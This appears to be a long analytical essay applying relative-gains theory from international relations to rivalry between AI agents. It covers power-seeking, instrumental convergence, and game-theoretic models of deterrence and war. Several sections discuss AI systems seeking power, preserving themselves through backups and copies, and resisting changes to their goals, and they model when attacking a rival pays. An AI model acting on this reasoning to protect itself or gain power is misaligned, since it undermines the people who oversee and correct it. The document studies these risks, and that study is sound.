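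Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, made a similar argument about security. When there are several major powers and alliances are fluid, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by reducing economic cooperation, and it must also consider whether economic conflict will make a potential enemy more threatening. He found little concern for relative economic gains in Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War or in American trade with Japan before the Second. Both pairs of countries later went to war, so these cases are better evidence of how states behaved than of whether they behaved wisely.

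### When many agents form two blocs

Snidal's result would not hold if the agents, however numerous, behaved like two blocs. Suppose there are four agents, and both bystanders would let B use their resources in a conflict with A. A then faces a single bloc that gains 5, so the bystanders no longer lower the average and the limit on k returns to 2/3. The same happens if each side has two members that share everything, since one pair gains 2 and the other gains 5.

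A large number of artificial agents may therefore matter little if most of them are copies that share a goal. But if each copy wanted resources for its own use, copies of the same system could compete with one another as unrelated systems would, and A could play them off against B. Agents from different developers could also form a bloc if they wanted similar things or feared the same rival.

By Liberman's argument, it probably matters how easily members of a bloc can change sides. If they can leave whenever someone offers better terms, A can hope to win some of them over, and B cannot count on their help in using its gains. Artificial agents might be better than states at making their allegiance permanent, for instance by building it into their successors. That would make an alliance more reliable for its members, but outsiders would lose much of the protection that comes from having many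 separate agents.

A can refuse without being certain that a bloc will form. Suppose there are four agents, and A thinks the two bystanders will either both join B or both stay independent. If A weighs the two outcomes by their probability, it accepts at every value of k only if it thinks the chance of them joining B is one in ten or less. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it refuses when k is above 1.5.

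The bystanders might also side with A. There would still be two blocs, and a formula based only on gains would still put the limit at 2/3, since A's side gains 2 and B gains 5. But if each bystander holds 1 unit, A's side would have 5 units after the deal to B's 6, whereas A alone would have 3. If A's worry is that B might attack, A is much safer than the formula implies, because the formula leaves out what the agents and their allies already have.

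## Which goals turn a rival's gain into a loss

Even if B could never attack, A's final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, might give it a reason to object to B's gains. Suppose A and B hold 50 units each, neither can harm the other, and a deal would raise A to 80 units and B to 120. Whether A signs depends on what it wants the units for.

### The same deal under different goals

If A always wants more resources, it signs. Its goal might be to run as many simulations as possible. If each unit supports the same number of simulations, the goal is linear in resources, and 80 units are worth 60 per cent more to A than 50. A satiable goal can be fully met with a limited amount. If A wants to keep one archive running and 20 units are enough for that, it is indifferent to the deal because it already has more than it can use. But if A wants the largest possible share of the total, it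 refuses, because its share would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. This would be a natural goal if the units were votes in an assembly.

| A's goal | At 50 and 50 | At 80 and 120 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many units as possible | 50 units | 80 units | Accepts |
| 20 units and no more | Fully met | Fully met | Indifferent |
| The largest possible share | 50% | 40% | Refuses |

A small gain in anything else it wants would be enough to persuade an indifferent agent to take the deal. An agent that values its share is much harder to persuade, because it would rather have 30 units to B's 20 than take the deal. Grieco's formula doesn't capture this goal because it compares gains, and an agent that starts ahead can gain more than its rival and still end up with a smaller share.

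### When the total is fixed

The deal doubles the number of units. If the total were fixed at 100, every unit B held would be one A could not have, so wanting more units would be the same as wanting a larger share. A linear agent would then resist every gain by B, even though it has no interest in its rank. If someone found 200 new units and offered A 50 of them, A would gladly let B have the other 150.

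Some of the resources that AI agents use today are fixed in this way, at least for a time. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists computing budgets, bandwidth, memory and execution slots. It also describes how agents that each request the amount best for themselves can together exceed the system's capacity, making it slow down or collapse. So even agents dividing a fixed total share an interest in not overloading the system.

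A fixed total of resources also doesn't mean the agents' interests are opposed. *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that in game theory the term applies to utilities, meaning how much each party values the outcome, although people also call theft and elections zero-sum because they only transfer money or power. If A needs 20 of the 100 units and B wants as many as it can get, B can take 80 before A loses anything.

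A total that is growing now may eventually reach a limit. Suppose 1,000 units are within reach, A and B will eventually claim all of them, and each will keep the share it has after the deal. Signing would then leave A with 400 units instead of 500, so a linear A should refuse unless the deal also raised the eventual total above 1,250, since 40 per cent of 1,250 is 500. An observer might think A refused because it cared about its relative position, when A had only estimated that the deal would raise the total too little.

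### Rivals that undo each other's work

A common example in writing about AI is an agent that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses it to explain why an agent would resist a change to its goals. If the agent came to want as few paperclips as possible, there would probably be fewer of them. Now suppose two agents have these opposite goals, so A makes paperclips and B destroys them. B's gains set back A's goal even if B never touches A or takes anything A could use.

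Suppose A wants only paperclips, and each of A's units makes one paperclip while each of B's destroys c paperclips. The deal gives A 30 more units and B 70 more, so it changes the number of paperclips by 30 − 70c, and A signs only if c is below 3/7. This is Grieco's formula rescaled, with c equal to k/(1 + k), where k is the weight on the gap between the agents' gains. A might therefore seem to act from envy or fear even though it cares only about paperclips.

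A loses c paperclips for every unit B gains, however many units there are in the world. A linear agent wouldn't mind a small gain by B unless that gain left less for A. Protecting A from attack wouldn't prevent the loss of paperclips, but A would stop objecting if B took up astronomy or the two agents merged their goals. An agent that wanted a larger share would still object to B's gains if B took up astronomy.

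### Useful power and scarce power

Few pairs of goals are as directly opposed as these. But a more general argument suggests that agents could want to hold each other back even if their goals had nothing to do with one another. It rests on instrumental convergence, an idea associated with Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Applied to rivals, the argument runs:

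1. Power helps an agent achieve most final goals.
2. Power is rivalrous, meaning that more for one agent leaves less for others.
3. So most agents would want others to have less power.

How convincing this is depends on what "power" means. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers power useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Tarsney defines it more exactly, saying that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every option that another does and some extra ones, an agent can never do worse in the first position and may do better. Tarsney can therefore prove that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar result, but notes that it assumes the agent can gain the extra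 options without any downside. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and can provoke others to respond.

Most real choices open some options and close others, so there may be no fact about which position is more powerful. Tarsney's proof is easiest to follow with four possible outcomes. In one position, A can rule out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In another, A can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If A thinks one outcome is terrible and the rest are fine, it prefers the first position, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the terrible outcome. If only one outcome is any good to A, it prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. A prefers a different position in each case, so no ranking of the two by power could predict both choices.

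Tarsney concludes that power helps with most goals in a limited sense. This conclusion is most useful for predicting how agents will behave when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but it may be of little use in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

The claim that power is rivalrous is weaker still. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any order, so by Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power at once. He thinks power is plausibly at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, because one agent can get its way only if the others can't prevent it. But he leaves open when an agent that seeks power would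 also seek to disempower others.

Whether A and B are rivals for power depends on whether their goals require control of the same things or draw on the same limited supply. Having different goals and refusing to defer may not be enough to make them rivals. If friends who want different toppings can each order a separate pizza, they can all get what they want. They would be rivals only if there were a single pizza or too little dough.

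Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which requires them to have very few such scruples. Scruples like these are much less of an obstacle to A turning down a deal, since refusing doesn't rob anyone. His objection still matters here if A has other goals that B's gains would serve. If A cares about B's welfare, for example, B's 70 extra units are a reason for A to sign.

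Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by counting possible goals. Some formal results show that most ways of reassigning an agent's values among outcomes would lead it to keep its options open. By the same method, if a person could help an old woman across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, most reassignments of that person's values would favour a crime. This wouldn't show that a decent person had been likely to become a criminal. So even if most possible goals gave an agent a reason to want its rivals weaker, it wouldn't follow that most actual agents would have such goals, because an agent's goals depend on how it acquires them.

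Weakening a rival may also reduce an agent's own options. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that rational agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, B might be able to offer A trades with 120 units that it couldn't offer with 50.

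### What the formal models found

The first formal models had only one agent. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an agent that can move resources between regions of its universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that the agent will exploit a region it cares nothing about if doing so yields more resources than it uses up and the surplus helps the agent elsewhere.

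They illustrated this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as enough bits in those regions start at 0, its best strategy is to burn all the bits, or all but one, in the region it is indifferent to. If B's units were in such a region, A would want them even if B were harmless. In this model, an agent trades only while trading gets it more of what it wants than taking would.

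This supports the claim that resources are useful for many goals, but it shows little about how rivals would treat each other. The model can include other agents only as part of the environment, and the agent must be able to predict how its actions will affect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that they still needed an account of how an agent deals with similarly powerful agents that compete for the same resources.

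In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues instead defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Their measure is roughly the average, across many possible goals, of the best result an agent could expect from its current position. They conjectured that agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense but, as Thorstad notes, they didn't prove it.

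In 2021 Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended the measure to games with several players. A player's power is the best it could do given what the others are actually doing. Suppose that two beginners play chess, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each plays so badly that a perfect opponent would beat it, so each has the power to win and their powers add up to 2. As they improve, they make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit. When neither could do better by changing its play, their powers add up to 0. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number. Stavrianos proved that in every such game the total of the players' powers is never below that number, and equals it only when every player is responding as well as possible to the others.

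The proof suggests that competent agents have less power to spare than incompetent ones. But it assumes that the players' interests are opposed, so it can't show that agents with unrelated goals would become rivals. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards could all have as much power as possible at once. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposed a measure of how far players' interests coincide. This might have covered the cases in between, but the paper left open how the measure relates to the scarcity of power.

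Harris and Suo (2022) tested unrelated goals by simulating two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI, in a maze of 31 cells. The human agent learned first, and the AI agent then learned how best to act given the human agent's fixed behaviour. Over many random pairs of goals, the human agent had less power when the AI agent stood at a junction, where the AI agent had more ways to move. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were statistically independent.

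Harris and Suo then stopped the agents from occupying the same cell. This reduced conflict when both agents were short-sighted, because they preferred to keep out of each other's way. It increased conflict when both were far-sighted, because the AI agent gained from positions where it could trap the human agent in a dead end.

These results show that unrelated goals can produce rivalry, but the setup made rivalry likely. Each agent's rewards depended on where both agents stood, so every move by the AI agent changed the rewards available to the human agent. Agents whose goals concerned only their own positions might have had much less to compete over. Harris and Suo described their findings as existence proofs, not a systematic study.

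A later experiment varied the agent's objective as well as its surroundings. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one user in a small grid that also contained a bystander. They measured how strongly the bystander's actions affected what happened next, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

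Both extremes come from the same condition, in which the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. When Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to infer the user's goal and help with it, the bystander lost influence in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent when they trained it to increase the user's influence over the future. They suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the second already took them into account. So how often the bystander lost influence depended heavily on the assistant's goal, even when the layouts were the same. This only weakly supports the conclusion that agents want others to have less, since the bystander's losses were side effects of helping the user.

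### Satiable goals and growth

People could try to build AI systems that need few resources to satisfy their goals, as Shulman (2010) proposed in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. In his analysis, an AI's willingness to turn to aggression depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get if aggression succeeded or if it failed.

After the deal, A has 80 of the 200 units. Suppose it could try to take everything, but would be left with nothing if it failed. If A values every unit equally, it should try when its chance of success is above 40 per cent, ignoring any damage from the conflict. But if A needs only 20 units and can count on keeping them, it has nothing to gain by trying.

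However, an agent may never be certain that it has enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a single mathematical statement, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Similarly, if 20 units give A a 99 per cent chance of preserving its archive, it has some use for more. It still has little reason to take risks, because it would gamble everything only if it thought its chance of success was above 99 per cent. But if A could take B's units without loss or risk, even a tiny improvement in its chance of preserving the archive would be enough reason to take them.

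Designers might instead have A accept any plan that is good enough, rather than search for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because A could get a good enough result by building another agent that does pursue the best result. B would then have to deal with that agent, even though A's own goal was modest.

Growth might achieve something similar without any change to the agents' goals. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that large growth favours sharing. For example, suppose each doubling of A's resources is worth the same to A, so that extra units matter less the more it has, and the total grows from 100 units to 100,000. The table compares A's gain from this growth if it keeps half of the total with the further gain it would get from having the other half too.

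| A's goal | Gain from growth, keeping half | Further gain from the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units and no more | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each doubling worth the same | About 10 doublings | 1 doubling |
| As many units as possible | 49,950 units | 50,000 units |
| The largest possible share | Nothing | 50 percentage points |

An agent that values each doubling of its resources equally gets most of what it could hope for by sharing, so it would be unwise to endanger the growth by fighting over the rest. A linear agent, which values each unit equally, also wants the growth and would accept much less than half to get it. But it would still want the other half, whose value to it has risen from 50 units to 50,000, about as much as it gained from the growth. An agent that wants the largest share gains nothing from growth.

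Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly argue that abundant resources would not be enough to make powerful AI systems leave humanity alone. An agent that could get far more energy in space would still have a reason to take what is on Earth, unless taking it used up more resources than it gained. Likewise, a linear A would leave B's units alone only if taking them used up more than it gained. The deal might bring that about, because B would be harder to rob with 120 units than with 50, but it would also leave B better able to take A's 80.

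## The threat of elimination

Even if A does not care about its rank and does not object to B's goals, it may refuse a deal because of what B might do afterwards. The worst outcome for A is elimination, meaning the permanent loss of its ability to pursue its goals. B could eliminate A by deleting it, shutting it down permanently, taking its resources or forcing a change in its goals. The threat of a smaller loss may also be enough to make A cautious.

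### Refusing a deal without caring about rank

The states in Powell's 1991 model want only absolute gains. They can profit by cooperating, but if one of them profits more, it may later be able to use its advantage in a war.

If an attacker would lose little by fighting, the state that gains less from an agreement can expect to lose more in a later war than it gains now. It therefore refuses the agreement, as neorealists predict, even though it cares only about its own payoff. If an attacker would lose a lot, neither state expects an attack, so unequal gains do no harm and the states cooperate, as institutionalists predict. The states have the same goals in both cases, and only the losses from using force differ.

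The deal between A and B can illustrate this logic, though the numbers are not Powell's. Signing gives A 3 units and B 6, while refusing leaves them with 1 each. Later, a prize of 30 units appears. The agents split it equally unless one fights for all of it. Each agent's chance of winning a fight is its share of their combined holdings. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by c units, whoever wins, and both keep the units they already had.

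If A refuses the deal, the two are evenly matched. Fighting would give each of them an expected 15 − c from the prize, which is less than the 15 each gets under peace, so neither attacks. A ends with 1 + 15 = 16 units.

If A signs, B holds 6 of the 9 units and wins a fight two times in three. B then expects 20 − c from fighting and 15 from sharing, so it attacks if c is below 5. In that case, A keeps its 3 units and expects 10 − c from the fight, or 13 − c in total. Even if c were 0, this would be less than the 16 A expects from refusing, so A refuses. If c is 5 or more, B gains nothing by attacking, so A ends with 3 + 15 = 18 units and should sign.

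| Cost of fighting (c) | B's gain from attacking | A's expected total if it signs | A's total if it refuses | Decision | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 | 16 | Refuses | 1.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 | Refuses | 2.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 16 | Refuses | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 18 | 16 | Signs | 0 |

The last column shows the relative-gains weight, k, at which Grieco's formula would give the deal the same value. At c = 4, signing leaves A 7 units worse off, and the formula's 2 − 3k equals −7 when k is 3. As c rises, k rises at first, because A loses more in a fight it cannot prevent. Once c is high enough to deter B, k drops to zero. A never cared about relative position, but someone who measured k at c = 4 and again at c = 5 might conclude that it had cared and then stopped.

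A value of k measured on one deal can also give the wrong answer on the next. Suppose c is 4 and a second deal would leave A with 4 units and B with 6. With k at 3, the formula puts the value of this deal at −3, so A should refuse. But B would now win a fight only 60 per cent of the time. It would expect 14 units from fighting and 15 from peace, so it would not attack. A would end with 19 units and should sign.

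Both results support Powell's reading of k as a summary of A's circumstances, at least for agents like these.

### What B cannot promise

When attacking uses up few units, B also loses from A's refusal to sign. If A signed and B kept the peace, A would end with 18 units and B with 21, compared with 16 each without a deal. B would therefore like to promise not to attack. But once B holds 6 units, it expects 26 − c from attacking, which is more than 21 whenever c is below 5. A can work this out in advance, so it won't believe the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to no deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

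Fearon (1997), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied a wider class of such problems. His example is territory, which states want for its own sake and which can also strengthen them in the next dispute. Computing power may be similar for artificial agents. If A and B both want machines and would also use them to fight, any division of the machines also divides the power to take them by force.

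The fight in the example depends on the agents having to split the prize equally. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) modelled two states that bargain over how to divide territory. They take turns making offers, and a state that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer, or attack. War gives the winner everything. A state gains from attacking when its chance of winning exceeds its present share of the territory by enough to outweigh the cost of fighting. In the example, B has two thirds of the power but only half of the prize. The difference is a sixth of 30, or 5 units, which gives the threshold for c.

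Equal power is therefore not always the safest arrangement. If B had two thirds of the power and also received two thirds of the prize, it would have no reason to fight as long as fighting had any cost. In Powell's model, states that know each other's payoffs always reach a settlement instead of going to war. A might likewise avoid a fight by offering B a larger share of the prize, though A would still end up with less because of B's new strength.

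War does occur in the model when each state is unsure how willing the other is to fight. Uncertainty can also make A refuse a deal that would probably have turned out well. Suppose fighting would cost each side either 2 units or 6, and only B knows which. Signing gives A an expected 11 units if the cost is 2 and 18 if it is 6. A should refuse if it thinks the chance of the lower cost is above two in seven. If the cost is in fact 6, A gives up 2 extra units for fear of an attack that B would not have made.

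Powell's 1996 model keeps the distribution of power fixed while the states bargain, which he called a significant limitation. A's difficulty arises because the deal changes that distribution.

### Grieco's criticism

In a 1993 debate on relative gains, Grieco called Powell's 1991 model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. In reply, Powell discussed what theorists can learn from different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints. Powell and Snidal both presented their work as drawing on realism as well as neoliberal institutionalism.

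Grieco's criticism partly holds for artificial agents. An agent that wants the largest share of all resources, or whose rival undoes its work, objects to the rival's gains even if nobody can use force. An agent may also object because it depends on its rival. If B supplied the electricity for A's machines, B could use a stronger position to raise the price without attacking.

Powell needed to show only that force could be enough to make an agent refuse unequal deals, not that it was the only source of concern about relative gains.

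### Would AI agents face the same pressure as states?

Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook, argues that they might. He starts from structural realism, another name for neorealism, and identifies five conditions under which states must seek power in order to survive:

- No authority protects the parties.
- They put survival ahead of their other goals.
- They are able to harm one another.
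- They act rationally and do not discount the future very steeply.
- They cannot be certain of one another's intentions.

He then asks whether AI systems could meet these conditions. An AI system outside the control of any company or government might have no one to protect it. One that worked for criminals could not ask the authorities for help without putting itself at risk. One that helped run an army would have the same reasons to seek power as the state it served. AI systems can also be harmed, for instance by hacking. Their developers often give them long-term goals and design them to be rational.

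Hendrycks offers two reasons to expect AI systems to preserve themselves. The first is instrumental convergence, meaning here that survival helps with most goals. The second is that agents which survive and spread their goals become more common, while the others die out. This can happen without any agent thinking about survival, but it requires enough agents, and enough competition among them, for differences in survival to affect which agents become common.

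The argument's conclusion is that such agents would seek power, which is not quite the same as caring about relative gains. The deal triples A's holdings, so A would sign if it only wanted more power. A has a reason to refuse only if its safety depends on how its power compares with B's, as it does when the two might fight. Hendrycks allows for this when he says that an agent may defend itself by building its own strength or by weakening others. By refusing the deal, A forgoes 2 units of strength and denies B 5.

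Hendrycks also gives several reasons why seeking power may not be worthwhile. One is that power, even when useful, may not be worth the effort of getting it. More money and political influence could help a household robot that has to fetch a carton of milk quickly, but it would almost certainly get the milk sooner by going to the shop. This reason does not fully apply to A, because turning down a deal takes no time. But a robot that will finish its errand this afternoon has little to fear from an attack next month, so it would probably accept the deal.

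Another reason is retaliation. Hendrycks points out that a group of agents may cooperate to stop any member that seeks too much power, and that an AI system's rivals may become more intelligent as it does. If c is 2 in the example, B attacks. But if other agents would make any attacker lose a further 3 units, attacking no longer pays and A can safely sign. The prospect of retaliation therefore discourages B from using force and lets A stop worrying about B's gains. How much it protects A depends on whether the other agents would accept losses of their own to punish B.

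Scruples of the kind Thorstad described might also restrain B, but they would reassure A only if A could tell that B had them.

### Copies, backups and successors

The premise about survival needs more care when applied to software than to states, because software can be shut down and later restored. Hendrycks describes an AI system that protects a sensitive database and runs on the same server. When it detects an intruder, it shuts down the server, which also turns the system off. This may be the best choice if the system is confident that its human operators will understand why it did so and restore it. Such a shutdown is not elimination, because the system expects to resume its work.

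A backup protects A only if someone whom B cannot reach has a copy and a reason to restart A. The file can do nothing until someone runs it on a working machine. If B has seized the machines that store the backup, B can leave it off or change its goals before running it. Another agent might agree to keep a copy and restart A as part of an alliance, but A would then be relying on that agent's promise.

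Restoring A from a backup would also not return what it had lost. In the example, the fight never threatened A's existence. Even with a perfect backup, A would refuse the deal because it stood to lose half of the prize and the cost of fighting. Elimination would add to that loss. If A valued everything it might do afterwards at 12 units, and losing the fight would end all of that, the two-in-three chance of losing would lower the deal's value by another 8 units. A perfect backup would remove only those 8 units from A's loss.

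A could spread the risk by running several copies of itself. If B had to attack three copies separately, and had a two-in-three chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all three only about 30 per cent of the time. But copies of one system probably have the same weaknesses. If an attack that worked on one copy always worked on the others, the chance of losing all three would be two in three. A might be safer with one ally built differently than with many copies of itself.

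Whether a surviving copy counts as survival depends on the agent's goal. If A's goal is to keep this particular copy running, other copies are no substitute. If its goal is for someone to finish a certain computation, any copy will do, and so will an unrelated system with the same goal. Such an agent would mind deletion much less than having its goals changed. A's goal would still be achieved if B deleted A and a successor finished the computation, but the computation might never get done if B kept A running and retrained it to do something else.

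An agent with this second kind of goal might sign a deal knowing that B would attack. Suppose that c = 2 and that B will use its resources partly for things that A also wants. If A signs, it expects 11 units for itself and 24 for B. If it refuses, each of them gets 16. Signing is better for A if it values a unit held by B at more than five eighths of a unit of its own. At c = 4, however, A should refuse even if it values B's units as highly as its own, because the fight would destroy 8 units and the deal would create only 7.

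### How much is a lead worth?

In the example, an agent with twice its rival's resources is twice as likely to win as the rival. In real conflicts, a lead may matter more or less than this. A common way to model the difference is to raise each side's resources to a power, m, before calculating its share. The example uses m = 1, and a higher m makes a lead count for more.

| m | B's chance of winning with 6 units against 3 | B attacks if c is below |
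|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 9 |
| 3 | 89% | 11.7 |

If each side would lose 4 units by fighting, A can sign when m is 0.5 but should refuse at the higher values of m. So an agent may know exactly what its rival will gain and still not know whether to care about that gain.

It is hard to say which row best fits conflict between AI systems. A single undiscovered flaw in a program might let a weak attacker defeat a much stronger opponent, so that a lead in resources would matter little. But an agent with more computing power might also be faster at finding flaws, repairing its own and exploiting its rival's, in which case a modest lead could be nearly decisive.

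A lead in time can matter as much as one in resources. Suppose B needs ten days to prepare an attack and A needs six to prepare a defence. If A starts three days after B, it is ready on day nine, but if it starts five days after, it is ready on day eleven, a day too late. So a head start can be decisive even when defending takes less time than attacking. The deal might give B such a head start if, for example, B could put its new machines to work sooner than A.

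A would also need to know whether B's lead will last. If A can copy B's improvements, the gap may close before the two have anything to fight over. If B can use its extra units to become more capable, and so gain still more units, A may have reason to refuse a deal that gives B even a small lead. Much of the worry about early leads among AI systems depends on this second possibility, and A cannot tell from the numbers in a single deal whether it holds.

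### When attacking is easier than defending

In both Powell's 1996 model and the example, neither attack nor defence has an advantage, so it makes no difference which side attacks. Giving one of them an advantage, by counting either an attacker's or a defender's units double in a fight, affects both the deal and A's alternative to it.

| Advantage | After the deal, B wins if it attacks | After the deal, B attacks if c is below | With no deal, either agent gains by attacking if c is below |
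|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's units count double | 80% | 9 | 5 |
| None | 67% | 5 | Never |
| Defender's units count double | 50% | Never | Never |

When defence has the advantage, A can sign at any positive cost of fighting. B is still twice as rich, but its wealth is of no use against A. This case best supports the institutionalists, since each agent can consider only its own gains.

When attack has the advantage, the deal makes B more dangerous, but A is no longer safe without it. If c were below 5, two agents with 1 unit each would both have a reason to strike first, so refusing the deal would keep A level with B but would not protect it. A neorealist who recommended refusal would have to argue that it at least left A less exposed.

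The deal might also give A a reason to attack. With an attacker's advantage and c at 2, A would expect 13 units of the prize from striking first, less than the 15 it would get in peace. But if B struck first, A would expect only 4. So A might start a fight it did not want because it expected B to start one otherwise. B could anticipate A's fear, which would give B another reason to attack quickly.

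Hendrycks notes that a state's beliefs about the balance between attack and defence also affect what it does. A state may attack when it should not because it underestimates its rivals' defences, or hold back when it could win because it overestimates them. Artificial agents might judge this balance better than governments do. They might also have more to hide, since an agent that described its defences to prove they were strong could show an attacker where to look for a weakness.

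### Peace can still be expensive

So far, A has had to choose between signing and refusing. It could also sign and spend some of its gains on protection. Suppose c is 2, neither attack nor defence has an advantage, and A buys defences that can't be used to attack. Each unit of payoff A spends adds one unit to its strength if B attacks. To deter B, which has a strength of 6, A needs a strength of about 4.6. It already has 3, so it must buy 1.6 more. This leaves A with 16.4 units of payoff, slightly more than the 16 it would get by refusing.

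A should therefore sign, and there is no war. But A spends four fifths of the 2 units it gains from the deal on defence, and would need to spend more if B could use some of its own gains to improve its means of attack. So the absence of war does not show that the two agents have nothing to fear from each other.

Fearon (2018) studied costs of this kind in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. In his model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter or conquer its rival and get its way on disputed issues short of war. Both states would be better off if they spent less on arms, but they can agree to cut spending only as long as each remains strong enough that the other would not gain by suddenly building up its forces and perhaps attacking.

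A simple example suggests why there is a limit. If two agents have 1 unit of arms each and one secretly adds 2 more, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If they have 10 units each, the same addition raises it only to about 55 per cent. With a prize of 30 units, the build-up is worth 7.5 units in the first case and about 1.4 in the second. At c = 2, only the first is worth fighting over. The more heavily armed pair is safer from surprise, but it has 20 units tied up in arms instead of 2.

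Artificial agents might give up less than states do to maintain their defences. A tank has little use in peacetime, whereas a machine that could defend A in an emergency might do ordinary work until then. The same flexibility makes a sudden build-up easier. If B could switch all 6 of its units from research to attack within an hour, a limit on how many units B assigned to attack would give A little protection. A would have to treat everything B owned as potential arms, including whatever B gained from a deal unrelated to fighting.

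## Discounting and time horizons

In the example from the last section, the deal brings A 2 units at once. If B attacks, A also loses 5 units of the later prize and c units in the fight because of the deal. A counted all of these at full value. But if the prize appears one period after the deal, an agent may care less about that period than about the period of the deal.

Let A give units in the second period a weight of δ, its discount factor. If c is below 5, B will attack, so signing is worth 3 + δ(10 − c) to A and refusing is worth 1 + 15δ. A therefore accepts only if

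δ < 2/(5 + c)

At c = 2 the threshold is about 0.29. An agent with a δ of 0.2 signs, because it values signing at 4.6 and refusing at 4, while an agent with a δ of 0.9 refuses, because it values signing at 10.2 and refusing at 14.5. Both expect the same attack if they sign, but only the patient agent gives it enough weight to give up 2 units now. If c is 5 or more, B has no reason to attack, and A signs however patient it is.

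Patience helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With Axelrod's payoffs, the fear of punishment keeps an agent from cheating only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. In both this game and the example, a patient agent gives more weight to what its partner may do later. The partner in the repeated game retaliates only if the agent cheats, so the agent can avoid the loss by keeping its word. But in the example B attacks even if A keeps every promise, so A can avoid the loss only by refusing to sign.

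Some deals would both tempt A to cheat and make B stronger. A can be patient enough to resist cheating and still impatient enough to accept B's growing strength, because the two thresholds can apply to different lengths of time. Fearon's model in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* includes a detection lag, the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond. The shorter the lag, the less patient the states have to be. Suppose A's δ is 0.25 over a year, which makes it more than 0.99 over a day. If B would catch A cheating within a day but would need a year to prepare an attack, A has good reason both to sign the deal and to keep it. Software may be able to monitor a deal much faster than governments can, but it may also be able to turn new resources into an attack much faster, in which case even a very impatient agent should worry.

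### Why patient rivals may fight even when they are equal

Patience can also lead to conflict between equals who, unlike A, face no deal that would make them the weaker side. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) showed this in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, using a model of conflict over time. The "shadow of the future" is the influence of later payoffs on present choices. In their model, the rivals waste more when they value the future more, when their resources could grow faster, when they start with more, and when conflict is more effective. In several later models, including one by Garfinkel and Skaperdas from 2000, war also becomes more likely as the rivals become more patient.

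*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives a simple model of two rivals who contest a prize in every period and cannot make a binding agreement to limit their arms. If they divide the prize peacefully, both must arm again in the next period, because each settlement rests on the threat of war. War is an investment in this model. It destroys part of the prize now, but the winner eliminates the loser, takes every later prize and no longer needs arms.

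Applied to A and B, suppose they are equally strong, a prize of 30 units appears in every period, and each spends e units per period on arms while both exist. Each expects half of the prize on average, whether they share it or fight. War costs each of them c once, but saves an expected e in every later period, which is worth eδ/(1 − δ) today. Fighting is therefore better for both if

δ > c/(c + e)

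If c is 2 and e is 1, they fight when δ is above 2/3. This assumes that they are indifferent to risk, so they value a 50% chance of getting everything as much as getting half for certain.

No division of the prize could make both rivals prefer peace to this war, because peace leaves them with less in total. To avoid the war, they would need a way to limit their arms. This need is more urgent when rivals are patient, because patient rivals also arm more heavily when they can choose how much to spend. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, if war destroys half of the prize, raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles each side's spending on arms.

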